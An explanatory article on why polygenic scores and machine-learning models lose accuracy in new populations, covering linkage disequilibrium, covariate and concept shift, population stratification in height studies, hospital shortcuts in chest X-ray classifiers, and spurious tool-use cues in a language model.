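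Geneticists often report linkage disequilibrium as r², which is also easy to confuse with r. *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a SNP whose r² with a causal variant is 0.8 in one population and 0.6 in another. Its relative accuracy is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%. Someone who mistook those figures for r would square them again and get 56%.

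### Predicting the loss for a whole score

Wang, Guo and colleagues, a separate team from the one that studied genetic distance, extended this reasoning to scores with many SNPs. Their formula for the expected relative accuracy can be written as

R₂² / R₁² ≈ ρ² × (h₂² / h₁²) × (A / B)² × (V₁ / V₂)

A = Σₖ { √[pₖ₂(1 − pₖ₂) / (pₖ₁(1 − pₖ₁))] × Σⱼ rⱼₖ₁rⱼₖ₂ }

B = Σₖ Σⱼ rⱼₖ₁²

Population 1 supplied the training data and population 2 is the new one. The terms are as follows.

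- ρ is the correlation between the causal variants' effects in the two populations. It is 1 if the effects match.
- h₂² / h₁² is the ratio of the trait's heritabilities. It falls if the outcome becomes noisier or if people differ less genetically.
- A / B compares how well the score's SNPs tag the causal variants in the two populations. Each k is a SNP in the score, each j is a causal variant, and rⱼₖ₁ and rⱼₖ₂ are the correlations between them. The square root adjusts for the frequency pₖ of each SNP in the score.
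- V₁ / V₂ is the variance of the score in the training population divided by its variance in the new one.

With a single tag that is equally common in both populations, A is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and B is 0.9² = 0.81. The square of their ratio is 0.44, as before.

The frequency terms capture uneven changes in the variance of SNPs, which leave the score's weights out of proportion. Suppose the score directly measures two causal SNPs that contribute equally to it in training. If the variance of both falls to a quarter, A / B is 0.5 and V₁ / V₂ is 4, so the product 0.5² × 4 is 1 and the formula predicts no loss from this source. If only one of them falls to a quarter, A / B is 0.75 and V₁ / V₂ is 1.6, so the product 0.75² × 1.6 is 0.90. A general loss of genetic variation enters through the heritability ratio instead, and the formula has no term for confounding.

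Most of the causal variants are unknown, so for each SNP in the score, the team treated every variant within 100,000 DNA letters and with an r² above 0.45 as a candidate, and averaged the correlations over the candidates. Earlier simulations had found the causal variant within that distance about 90% of the time. The team then set ρ and the heritability ratio to 1, which gives the expected accuracy if only linkage disequilibrium and allele frequencies differ.

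They tested the method on simulated traits, using the real genotypes of 351,983 UK Biobank participants. Causal variants had the same effects in every group, and heritability was also the same. Average relative accuracy was about 91% for South Asian ancestries, 77% for East Asian ancestries and 46% for African ancestries, so a score can lose more than half its accuracy without any difference in causal effects or heritability. The method's predictions were within about 5% of the simulated results. When they assumed that the score's own SNPs were causal, which leaves only the frequency differences, their predictions for African ancestries were on average about twice the true figure. Changes in tagging therefore mattered more than changes in the frequencies of the score's SNPs.

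For real traits, they divided the expected loss by the observed loss:

share of loss explained = (1 − expected relative accuracy) / (1 − observed relative accuracy)

If the formula predicts a relative accuracy of 80% and the real figure is 60%, the predicted loss is 0.2, the actual loss is 0.4, and the share explained is 50%. For height, linkage disequilibrium and allele frequencies explained 24% of the loss in the South Asian group, 38% in the East Asian group and 72% in the African group. Of the eight traits the team studied, those with a clear loss had average shares of 37%, 57% and 86% in the same three groups.

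These shares are probably somewhat too high. The formula assumes that each causal variant explains the same amount of variation, whatever its frequency. In simulations that relaxed this assumption, scores transferred about 2 percentage points better than the method predicted in the South Asian group and 8.5 points better in the African group. The analysis also covered only common variants. Because all the participants lived in Britain, the analysis may understate how much differences in environment contribute to losses between countries.

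### Results for 54 traits

In *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes*, Alemu, Young and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to many more traits, including education, personality and smoking. Their scores used about 2.9 million SNPs, whereas Wang, Guo and colleagues had used only SNPs that passed the strict GWAS threshold. The averages for UK Biobank were as follows.

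| Ancestry of the sample | Expected relative accuracy | Observed relative accuracy | Share of loss explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 36% | 28% | 83% |
| East Asian | 79% | 31% | 33% |
| South Asian | 87% | 54% | 25% |

The columns average over slightly different sets of traits, so the last one does not follow exactly from the other two.

In the African ancestry sample, differences in tagging and allele frequency predict most of a very large loss of accuracy. In the East Asian sample they predict a loss of 21 percentage points, but the actual loss was 69. Alemu and colleagues suggest that lower heritability or differences in causal effects may account for much of the remainder. They couldn't test the heritability explanation properly because they had only 2,216 East Asian and 11,413 South Asian participants, which made their estimates too imprecise. Tagging and allele frequency explained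 the smallest share of the loss, about 10% in both Asian samples, for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Smoking is the leading cause of that disease, so differences in smoking may well matter more there than differences in tagging.

The results also depended on where people lived. Alemu and colleagues repeated the analysis for people with African ancestries in the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans. The explained share was significantly higher than in UK Biobank for body mass index, height and education, among other traits, and significantly lower for migraine and depression. Some of this may be because the two studies defined the traits differently.

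### Shares above 100%

For some traits in the African ancestry sample, the scores transferred better than the formula predicted, so tags and frequencies accounted for more than 100% of the loss. The shares for total, non-HDL and LDL cholesterol were between 126% and 142%, too far above 100% to be chance. For example, if the formula predicts a relative accuracy of 30% and the real figure is 50%, the predicted loss is 70% and the actual loss is 50%, so the share is 0.7 / 0.5, or 140%.

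One variant probably accounts for part of the cholesterol result. Wang, Guo and colleagues had already noticed a SNP with an unusually large effect on LDL cholesterol, 0.49 standard deviations per copy. Its frequency is 3% in people with European ancestries and 16% in people with African ancestries. It explains 1.5% of the variation in LDL among Europeans. If its effect is the same in both groups, it explains about 6.5% among people with African ancestries, because it is more common there. When the team removed this SNP from the score, relative accuracy in the African group dropped from 40% to 16%. The formula handles such a variant badly because it lowers the predicted accuracy when the variant increases the variance of the score, V₂, but doesn't account for the extra variation in cholesterol that the variant explains.

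Higher heritability in the new population could also push the explained share above 100%. Heritability can differ considerably between populations, in either direction. *Polygenic prediction for underrepresented populations through transfer learning* reports estimates for diastolic blood pressure of 8.6% in an East Asian population and 3.9% in a European one. When Alemu and colleagues added heritability to the calculation for African ancestries, the explained share for height rose to nearly 100%, but the shares for LDL and HDL cholesterol stayed above 100%. Alemu and colleagues list inaccurate estimates of linkage disequilibrium and allele frequencies as other possible reasons. The share for non-HDL cholesterol remained above 100% even with family-based scores, which remove much of the confounding.

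Some values exceed 100% because this percentage compares a prediction with an outcome rather than measuring a share of a fixed total. The causes left out of the prediction can also offset one another. Suppose tags and frequencies alone would cut relative accuracy to 50%. If differences in effects halve it again and a doubling of heritability brings it back to 50%, the explained share is exactly 100%, even though two other causes affected accuracy. An average of 83% is therefore good evidence that tags and frequencies matter a great deal for African ancestries, but it doesn't limit the other causes to 17%.

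### Are causal effects the same across populations?

Accuracy can fall steeply even when the estimated effects are similar across groups. *A multi-population phenome-wide association study of genetically-predicted height* tested a height score in American military veterans. The score explained 18% of the variation in height among European Americans and 4.8% among African Americans, a relative accuracy of about 27%. The study also re-estimated the effects of the score's 3,290 SNPs in each group and fitted a line comparing them with the original estimates. The slope was 0.87 in European Americans and 0.78 in African Americans, a much smaller difference. But many of these SNPs are tags, so their estimated effects reflect both the causal effects and the correlations between tag and cause.

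Hu, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes*, found a way to separate changes in tag correlations from changes in causal effects. They studied 8,003 UK Biobank participants with mostly African ancestry, who had inherited an average of about 11.5% of their DNA from European ancestors. Within those European segments, tags keep roughly the correlations they have in Europeans, but the rest of the genome and the environment are those of someone with mostly African ancestry. If that genetic background or environment altered the effects of causal variants, a European segment should predict traits differently in these participants than in white British people.

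The team built scores from a GWAS of 343,047 white British participants. For each of the 8,003 people, they calculated one score from the European segments and another from the African segments, subtracting the average expected from the allele frequencies of each ancestry. Without this adjustment, the method underestimated how similar the effects were. They then regressed each trait on both scores, which gives the average change in the trait per unit of each one, and calculated

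ratio = (slope for European segments in people with African ancestry) / (slope in British people)

A ratio of 1 means that the European segments work equally well in both groups. Across 53 traits, the combined estimate was 0.98 ± 0.07. A few traits, including two measures of lung function, deviated from 1, but none did so clearly after correction for the number of traits tested. The African segments had only about a third of the predictive power of the European ones. Changes in tagging and allele frequencies can explain that gap, but differences in environment can't, because both kinds of segment sit in the same people.

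The ratio compares average effects, and it equals the correlation between effects only if effects are equally large overall in the two groups. A lower correlation could give the same ratio if effects were larger in people with African ancestries, but the larger effects would have to offset the lower correlation across dozens of unrelated traits, which Hu and colleagues consider unlikely. Other methods have produced much lower correlations, including an average of only about 0.5 across 26 traits in UK Biobank. Hu and colleagues don't claim to have settled the disagreement, but they suspect that the way those methods scale genotypes may be responsible. Dividing each SNP by its standard deviation in each population can make the same effect per copy look different when allele frequencies differ.

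Their result fits Alemu and colleagues' finding that tags and frequencies predict most of the loss for African ancestries. It is weak evidence about East and South Asian ancestries, where most of the loss remains unexplained, because the 8,003 participants did not come from those groups. The result also comes only from Britain. Hu and colleagues think it probably rules out interactions between genes as a major cause of poor portability anywhere, since these would operate in Britain too. But larger differences in environment between countries could still change effects. Effects can also vary even when their average is equal, and Hu and colleagues found differences between men and women.

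### Splitting a neural network's loss in two

Researchers can't apply the genetic formula to a neural network, because they have neither a list of its causal features nor reference data on how those features correlate in each population. They usually settle for a coarser split. Part of the loss comes from a change in which inputs occur, known as covariate shift, and part comes from a change in the relation between inputs and labels, known as concept shift. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) expresses this as

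E₁[Z₁] − E₀[Z₀] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

Z₀(x) is the model's average loss on training cases with input x, and Z₁(x) is its average loss on new cases with that input. E₀ and E₁ are averages over the training inputs and the new inputs. The term in round brackets applies the training losses to the new mix of inputs, and the final term adds the change in loss for the same inputs.

Suppose 80% of the scans at one hospital are easy and 20% are hard, and a classifier misclassifies 5% of the easy scans and 30% of the hard ones. Its overall error rate is 10%. At a new hospital, half of the scans are hard, and the error rate on hard scans rises to 40% while the rate on easy scans stays at 5%, so the overall rate is 22.5%. With the new mix of scans but the old error rates, it would be 17.5%. The change in inputs therefore accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the increase, and the change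 in the relation between inputs and labels accounts for the other 5.

The order of the calculation affects the answer. In the hospital example, changing the error rates before the mix assigns 2 points to the relation and 10.5 to the inputs. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) averages the results over all possible orders, a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. This assigns 3.5 points to the relation and 9 to the inputs.

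Zhang and colleagues also show that data alone can't determine how to divide the loss among its causes. In their example, a model's performance drops by the same amount whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. The whole drop comes from a change in the inputs in the first case, and from a change in how common the labels are in the second. Their method therefore requires researchers to know the causal relations among the variables and to observe all of them.

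They applied it to tumour detection in tissue images from five hospitals. They took features from an image network trained on ordinary photographs, fitted a simple classifier for each hospital and tested it at the other four. They assumed that the image determines the label, because pathologists had labelled the tissue by looking at the images. On that assumption, most of the drop in accuracy came from the change in inputs.

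### Comparing only the inputs that both datasets contain

Both methods need to know how the model would have performed on the new inputs under the old conditions. If the training data contain no inputs of that kind, there is nothing to estimate this from. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare losses only where the datasets overlap. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of input x in the training data and the new data, they define a shared distribution

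s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

which is large only where both densities are. To estimate it, they train a second classifier to tell which dataset an input came from. They then give more weight to the training examples that look like new data, and to the new examples that look like training data. The difference between the two weighted losses measures the change in the relation. The rest of the loss comes from the change in inputs, which they divide into the step from the training inputs to the shared ones and the step from the shared inputs to the new ones.

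They tested the method on a case where they knew why accuracy fell. They trained a model on West Virginia census data to predict whether people had jobs, but left out education. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The method assigned 6.3 points of the loss to the relation between inputs and employment, and 0.8 and 1.4 points to the two input steps. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

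This can happen even if education has the same effect on employment across the states. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so someone with the same recorded characteristics may have a different chance of being employed there. The recorded inputs were proxies for an unrecorded cause, much as a tag SNP is. A large change in the relation between those inputs and employment therefore doesn't show that any causal effect has changed.

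Knowing how the loss divides can also help in choosing a remedy. When Cai and colleagues trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population, nearly all of the 17-point loss came from inputs that the training data lacked. Collecting data on older people raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but too few of them, giving them more weight was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

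The neural network experiment used satellite images from before 2013 for training and from 2016 onwards for testing. It compared ordinary training with DANN, a method that pushes a network towards features that look the same in the old and new images. Here x was the list of activations in the network's second-to-last layer. The figures are percentage points of accuracy lost.

| Source of the loss | Ordinary training | DANN |
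|---|---|---|
| Training inputs to shared inputs | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| Relation between features and labels | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| Shared inputs to new inputs | 4.6 | 1.5 |

DANN greatly reduced the loss from changed inputs, as intended. But the relation between its features and the labels was much less stable, and the network did no better on the new images. Both networks saw the same data, so how the lost accuracy divides between the two causes depends on a network's features as well as on the shift.

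### When the inputs do not overlap

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that when the training inputs and new inputs don't overlap, the usual measure of a changed relation between inputs and labels can take any value. They instead pair inputs from the two sets so that the total distance within pairs is small, then measure how much the paired labels differ. Combined with the distance between the inputs, this gives an upper limit on the error in the new data. When they trained image networks on coloured digits, the limit tracked the error closely throughout training. On pictures of objects in different styles, it was much looser but followed the same trend. However, paired images can be quite different and have different correct labels, so a pure change in inputs can be partly counted as a changed relation.

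*Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026) proposes a measure that avoids this problem. Two classifiers predict which dataset a case came from, one using only the input and the other using both the input and the label. If the label improves the prediction, the relation between input and label has changed. If only the inputs have changed, the measure is ideally exactly zero. But it is also zero when the inputs don't overlap at all, because the input alone then identifies the dataset, so a zero in that case is no evidence that the relation stayed the same.

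Even an exact split would leave several of the five causes mixed together. Different effects, noisier labels and confounding can all change the relation between inputs and labels. A shortcut can show up in either part, depending on what counts as the input. If x is the whole picture, the Waterbirds classifier loses accuracy because the inputs change: pictures of waterbirds on land become more common, but the correct label for each picture stays the same. If x is only the background, the same loss comes from a changed relation, because land predicts a landbird less reliably. A polygenic score built from tags is closer to the background-only case, because its inputs often don't include the causal variants.

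## How confounding enters a model and adds up

Confounding can give a variant a large weight even if neither it nor any of its neighbours affects the trait. *Beware the chopsticks gene* (Hamer and Sirota, 2000) illustrates this with an invented study. A geneticist asks several hundred students how often they eat with chopsticks, tests their DNA, and finds a marker that accounts for nearly half of the variation. The result holds up at a second university. The geneticist later learns that the marker belongs to an immune-system gene that has nothing to do with chopsticks. Its allele frequencies differ between students of Asian and European descent, who use chopsticks to different extents for purely cultural reasons.

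Repeating the study didn't expose the mistake because ancestry and culture were correlated at both universities. The error is obvious with chopsticks, but Hamer and Sirota point out that a study of schizophrenia in Irish Americans and Italian Americans could have the same flaw and still get published. *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics* (Benning, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asthma in the United States. African Americans breathe more polluted air on average, and pollution raises the risk of asthma. A GWAS that doesn't adequately adjust for this could wrongly attribute the extra risk to variants that are more common in African Americans.

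### Where the false weight comes from

Take two groups of equal size. An allele has a frequency of 0.2 in the first group and 0.8 in the second, so people carry 0.4 and 1.6 copies on average. The allele does nothing, but the second group's environment raises the trait by 1 unit. The regression slope is the covariance between copies and trait, divided by the variance in copies:

covariance = ¼ × (1.6 − 0.4) × 1 = 0.30

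variance in copies = 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 + ¼ × (1.6 − 0.4)² = 0.32 + 0.36 = 0.68

slope = 0.30 / 0.68 = 0.44

The 0.32 is the variance within each group, and the 0.36 comes from the difference between the groups' averages. The factor of ¼ arises because each group's average lies half that difference from the overall average, and variance squares the distance. A GWAS that pooled the groups would estimate an effect of 0.44 units per copy. Within either group the slope is 0, because there is no environmental difference.

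*Testing for differences in polygenic scores in the presence of confounding* gives the general version, which splits the estimated effect of a variant into three parts:

estimated effect = β + (uᵀG) / (GᵀG) + (eᵀG) / (GᵀG)

G lists how many copies of the variant each person carries, minus the average, and β is the variant's causal effect. The list u gives the combined effect of each person's other variants, and e gives the effect of each person's environment. The middle term includes the effects of nearby causal variants that this one tags and of distant ones that are more common in the same people. In the two-group example, the first two terms are 0 and the last is 0.44.

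### A thousand small biases

Few variants differ in frequency as much as 0.2 and 0.8 between groups that a GWAS would pool. Suppose instead that there are 1,000 variants, none with any effect, and each has a frequency of 0.49 in one group and 0.51 in the other. Some are more common in the first group and some in the second. The environment again adds 1 unit in the second group, and the trait has a variance of 1 within each group. For a variant that is more common in the second group,

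slope = (¼ × 0.04 × 1) / 0.50 = 0.02

For a variant that is more common in the first group, the slope is −0.02. Each variant explains 0.02² × 0.50 / 1.25, or about 0.016%, of the trait's variance, where 1.25 is the total variance, including the difference between the groups. A GWAS would need roughly 185,000 people to give such a variant an even chance of passing the usual significance threshold.

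Summing the variants produces a large difference between the groups. The sign of each variant's slope matches the direction of its frequency difference, so every variant raises the second group's average score relative to the first. Each contributes 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008 units, so 1,000 of them contribute 0.8 units. If the variants are independent within groups, the within-group variance of the score is 1,000 × 0.02² × 0.50 = 0.2, which gives a standard deviation of 0.45. The groups' average scores are therefore 1.8 within-group standard deviations apart.

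| Variants in the score | Difference in average score | Difference in within-group standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 5.7 |

With 10,000 variants, the predicted difference is eight times the real one. A GWAS tests variants separately, so each slope reflects the same environmental difference, and adding the slopes counts it repeatedly. Removing correlated variants wouldn't help much, because the correlation between any two of these variants is below 0.001 in absolute value.

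A larger sample wouldn't help either. In a GWAS of 10,000 people, the random error in each slope would be nearly as large as the slope itself. But some of these errors are positive and others negative, so they mostly cancel, and the difference between the groups would still be within a few hundredths of 0.8.

The 1,000-variant score has an R² of about 0.09 in the pooled population and 0 within each group, so a held-out test in the pooled population would make it look modestly useful. Real scores also contain causal variants, which can make the problem harder to notice. *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* simulates stratification together with causal variants that are equally common in both groups. The resulting score predicts differences between individuals within each group, as a good score should, but it also falsely shows a large genetic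 difference between the groups.

### The evidence for selection on height

Northern Europeans are taller on average than southern Europeans. Starting in 2012, a series of papers reported that alleles associated with greater height were more common in the north, and that chance changes in allele frequency could not explain the pattern. They concluded that natural selection was responsible. Most relied on estimates from GIANT, an international consortium whose 2014 analysis combined 79 separate GWAS with a total of 253,288 people.

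Several lines of evidence seemed to agree. Studies of siblings, which stratification should not bias, gave similar results. So did the singleton density score, which measures whether an allele has recently become more common in one population. The score uses singletons, variants that appear only once in a sample and are usually recent mutations. An allele that has spread quickly has had little time to collect new mutations nearby, so the nearest singleton tends to be further away. In Britain, the score suggested that height-increasing alleles had been spreading for about 2,000 years.

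In 2019 two teams, one including researchers from the original studies, repeated the analyses with estimates from UK Biobank. Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019, *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*) divided the genome into 1,700 blocks and took the SNP most strongly associated with height from each. With GIANT's estimates, average scores rose clearly from southern to northern Europe. With UK Biobank estimates, the trend disappeared in all four versions of the analysis.

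Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019), in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, also found much smaller differences between populations, and their ranking changed. The correlation between the singleton density score and the strength of a SNP's association with height fell from 0.078 with GIANT to a magnitude of about 0.01 with UK Biobank and was no longer statistically significant. Berg and colleagues still found weak signals in some of their analyses.

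### What had gone wrong

Berg and colleagues found that the effects estimated in GIANT and UK Biobank mostly agreed, with an r² of 0.78 across 1,652 leading SNPs. But alleles that were more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to have more positive effects on height in GIANT than in UK Biobank. The difference in frequency explained only about 6% of the variation in the disagreement, but as in the 1,000-variant example, a small bias in a consistent direction was enough to distort the sum.

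GIANT's participants came from many countries, and each of its 79 studies adjusted for ancestry separately, using principal components. Sohail and colleagues suggest that some of the studies were too small for the adjustment to work well. UK Biobank's British participants have much more similar ancestry. When Berg and colleagues removed the adjustment for ancestry from the British analysis, the evidence for selection did not return, so the participants' similarity probably mattered more than the adjustment. When Sohail and colleagues removed it from an analysis of UK Biobank participants with diverse ancestries, the estimates showed the same kind of bias as GIANT's.

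Most of the confounding came from weakly associated variants. When Sohail and colleagues used only SNPs that passed the strict GWAS threshold, the two datasets gave similar results, and a smaller north-south difference remained. Adding SNPs that did not pass the threshold made the difference larger when they used GIANT's estimates.

The supporting evidence failed for several separate reasons. A computational error in the largest sibling dataset, which had about 17,500 pairs, had reintroduced stratification. The team responsible released corrected estimates in November 2018, which no longer showed evidence of selection.

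Two smaller replications re-estimated the effects in new samples but used GIANT to choose the SNPs. That can cause bias even if the new estimates are correct. Stratification in GIANT makes the estimated effect of a height-increasing allele too large if the allele is more common in the north and too small if it is more common in the south. SNPs with larger estimated effects are more likely to be chosen, so the selection includes too many height-increasing alleles that are more common in the north.

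The singleton density score also partly reflected the north-south difference. Northern Europeans are less genetically diverse and have fewer singletons, so alleles that are common in the north tend to look as though they have spread recently. GIANT's bias made the same alleles look as though they increase height, so the two apparently independent measures agreed.

A further check used LD Score regression, which compares SNPs by how strongly they correlate with their neighbours. A SNP with many correlated neighbours should pick up more causal effects, whereas researchers assumed that stratification would affect all SNPs about equally. Berg and colleagues found that this assumption fails because allele frequencies also differ more between populations in regions of strong linkage disequilibrium. This is probably because selection against harmful mutations in those regions amplifies random changes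 in the frequencies of neighbouring variants.

There may still have been some selection on height, but the evidence for it is far weaker than it looked before 2019. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, a later study of siblings, found a correlation of 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.020) between the singleton density score and association with height. The correlation in its ordinary GWAS was 0.022.

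### Comparing average scores between groups

A difference in average polygenic scores is therefore poor evidence of a genetic difference in the trait. *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* (Kleman, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds that populations can differ in the frequencies of causal alleles without differing in their average genetic value (the sum of the causal effects). One population may have more trait-increasing alleles at some positions and fewer at others, so the differences cancel out. In the paper's simulations, the amount of genetic variance due to frequency differences was uncorrelated with the difference in average genetic value.

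A score may also be missing causal variants, and its tags work differently in each population. The trait measurements can be biased too, for example if doctors diagnose a disease more readily in one group. These problems can widen or narrow the gap between the averages, so the direction of the error is hard to predict.

*How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* shows how unstable the averages can be. It uses a score for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from a GWAS that had found almost no heritability, so the score had practically no predictive value. The European average was still nearly one standard deviation below the global average. When the weights came from a family-based GWAS instead, four of the five population groups moved to the other side of the global average. For cognitive performance, changing one setting in the method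 used to build the score reordered the groups.

Researchers sometimes adjust scores so that their average no longer depends on ancestry. This adjustment can remove real differences as well as false ones. Skin pigmentation is highly heritable and differs strongly between populations for genetic reasons, yet Kleman and colleagues found that the standard adjustment removed all group differences from a pigmentation score. An analyst who doesn't already know the true differences can't tell whether the raw or the adjusted averages reflect them better.

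Direct comparisons of disease rates with ancestry can also be confounded by environment. Kleman and colleagues cite a study of African Americans in which 30 diseases were significantly correlated with genetic ancestry, 28 of them more common in people with more African ancestry. Such a consistent pattern is difficult to explain genetically if most of the traits evolved without selection or under selection for a stable average, but unequal living conditions and health care could produce it.

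Siblings share a family environment, so differences in ancestry between them can sometimes give better evidence of genetic differences than comparing the average scores of groups that live in different environments. *Ancestral genetic components are consistently associated with the complex trait landscape* used this approach in UK Biobank. It reports that heart rate, platelet count and bone density are associated with descent from different prehistoric European populations.

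### Scores with thousands of variants

If biases accumulate across weakly associated variants, scores with many such variants deserve particular suspicion. Aw, McRae and colleagues (2024), in *Highly parameterized polygenic scores tend to overfit to population stratification*, note that the median score in a large public catalogue has 5,578 variants. They argue that many of the weights are effectively random, and that even random weights can pick up population structure. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that any score is proportional to

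w₁u₁ + (s₂/s₁)w₂u₂ + (s₃/s₁)w₃u₃ + …

Here u₁ gives people's positions along the first principal component, u₂ their positions along the second, and so on. The s terms measure how much people vary along each component, and the w terms depend on the score's weights. With random weights, the w terms are similar in size on average, so the first few components contribute most because people vary most along them.

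To test this, Aw and colleagues created 200 scores by assigning random weights to a randomly chosen 10% of variants. They added each score to models of 141 traits in UK Biobank that already included age, sex and 20 principal components. For 126 of the traits, the random scores improved predictions more than they did when the team shuffled trait values among people. The improvement tended to be larger for traits that followed the first principal component more closely, though the correlation was only 0.3.

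The difference between groups grows in the 1,000-variant example because training gives each variant the sign that matches the environmental difference. With random weights, the variants would push the groups apart in random directions, and a typical difference would be about 0.06 within-group standard deviations regardless of the number of variants.

In a second experiment, Aw and colleagues took trained scores for 103 traits and shuffled the weights among the weakly associated variants, those with p-values between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵. They then compared the original scores with 100 shuffled versions. One measure was how steadily the trait rises from one score percentile to the next, and only 29 of the original scores clearly beat the shuffled ones on it. Another was cosine similarity, which resembles a correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first. On that measure, the scores that didn't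 clearly beat their shuffled versions tended to follow the first principal component more closely.

The result depends heavily on the choice of measure. When Aw and colleagues used the ordinary correlation between score and trait, all 103 original scores beat the shuffled ones. They suggest that overfitting during training may explain this. The test people were not in the training data, so fitting random noise wouldn't have helped, but fitting population structure could have, because both sets of people came from the same population.

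Beating the shuffled scores wouldn't prove that the weights are causal, either. The score in the 1,000-variant example would beat its shuffled versions in the pooled population, because shuffling would break the match between the slopes and the frequency differences. The shuffling test can show that individual weights add little, but it can't separate causal effects from confounding that training has aligned across variants. The experiment also used only one method of building scores and adjusted the GWAS for only ten principal components.

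### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

An image classifier can learn where a picture came from in much the same way. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. The share labelled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in a hospital network in Indiana. The researchers trained a standard image network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together, then tested it on new X-rays.

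They measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH combined | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on the combined images than on either hospital's images alone. Most of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and most of the healthy lungs from the NIH, so recognising the hospital was often sufficient to rank a pneumonia case above a healthy lung. Ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

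Zech and colleagues then varied the link between hospital and disease. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When the rate was the same at both hospitals, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but was only 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana data included just 39 cases of pneumonia, so the drop there from 0.732 to 0.641 is uncertain, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is too large to be due to chance.

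A separate network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified it for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One obvious cue was a metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right. Another network distinguished images taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department every time. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with their colours inverted. Data from a single hospital can therefore contain the same kind of confounding.

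Later work found similar problems. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* found that classifiers lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. *RoentMod* (2025) used a generative model to add signs of one disease to normal X-rays, which changed the predicted probability of other diseases in every classifier tested. Adding a lung mass, for example, raised the predictions for all other findings even in the model that seemed to use shortcuts least. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) still treats hospital codes printed on images as a concern, particularly when a classifier trained at a large hospital moves to a clinic whose scanner prints a different code or none.

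### Cues for using tools

Shortcuts can also affect the steps a model takes to reach an answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions using web search and a Python interpreter. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct final answers. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually call for a search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for Python.

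In one set of runs, the team added a cue to every factual question but to none of the maths problems, with a different cue in each run. One cue was a label that looked like a reference to a web index but carried no information about whether a search was necessary. They then tested the model on each maths problem with and without the label.

On a set of school maths problems, the model searched the web 40.1% of the time with the label and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 83.0% and 84.4%, so checking only the answers would not have revealed the shortcut. On harder problems, the label raised the search rate from 2.7% to 22.6%. A second cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, raised it from 1.7% to 23.4%.

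The shortcut did not always form. In runs where the team instead added cues related to programming to the maths problems, the cues caused little or no extra use of Python on factual questions. Training had raised the model's accuracy from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but had barely changed it on maths, so Yang and colleagues suggest that a model must learn to use a tool well before it can associate a cue with that tool. The cues' meaning also seemed to matter, because adding the programming cues to factual questions raised the search rate on maths problems by at most 3.5 percentage points.

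The strength of the correlation also mattered. Among training questions with the formatting cue, the team varied the share that were factual. When 80% were factual, the cue still raised the search rate on the harder maths problems by 11.7 points, but at 70% it had no effect. The exact threshold is uncertain because each condition had only one training run. The competence explanation also rests on a single model and two kinds of task.

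Yang and colleagues largely removed the shortcut by having a second language model judge each tool call and penalising the unnecessary ones. The search rate on maths problems then fell to 0.3% or less, with or without a cue, and accuracy did not drop. The method works when a judge can recognise an unnecessary action without knowing which cue caused it.

### Many weak cues or one strong cue

Weak cues can add up to a strong one if there are many of them and they are largely independent. If each of m independent cues separates two groups by δ within-group standard deviations, and the model gives them all the right sign and equal weight, together they separate the groups by δ × √m. In the 1,000-variant example δ is 0.057, so it would take about 2,800 variants to match a single cue that separates the groups by 3 standard deviations. A genome can supply that many, but cues that largely repeat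 one another add much less.

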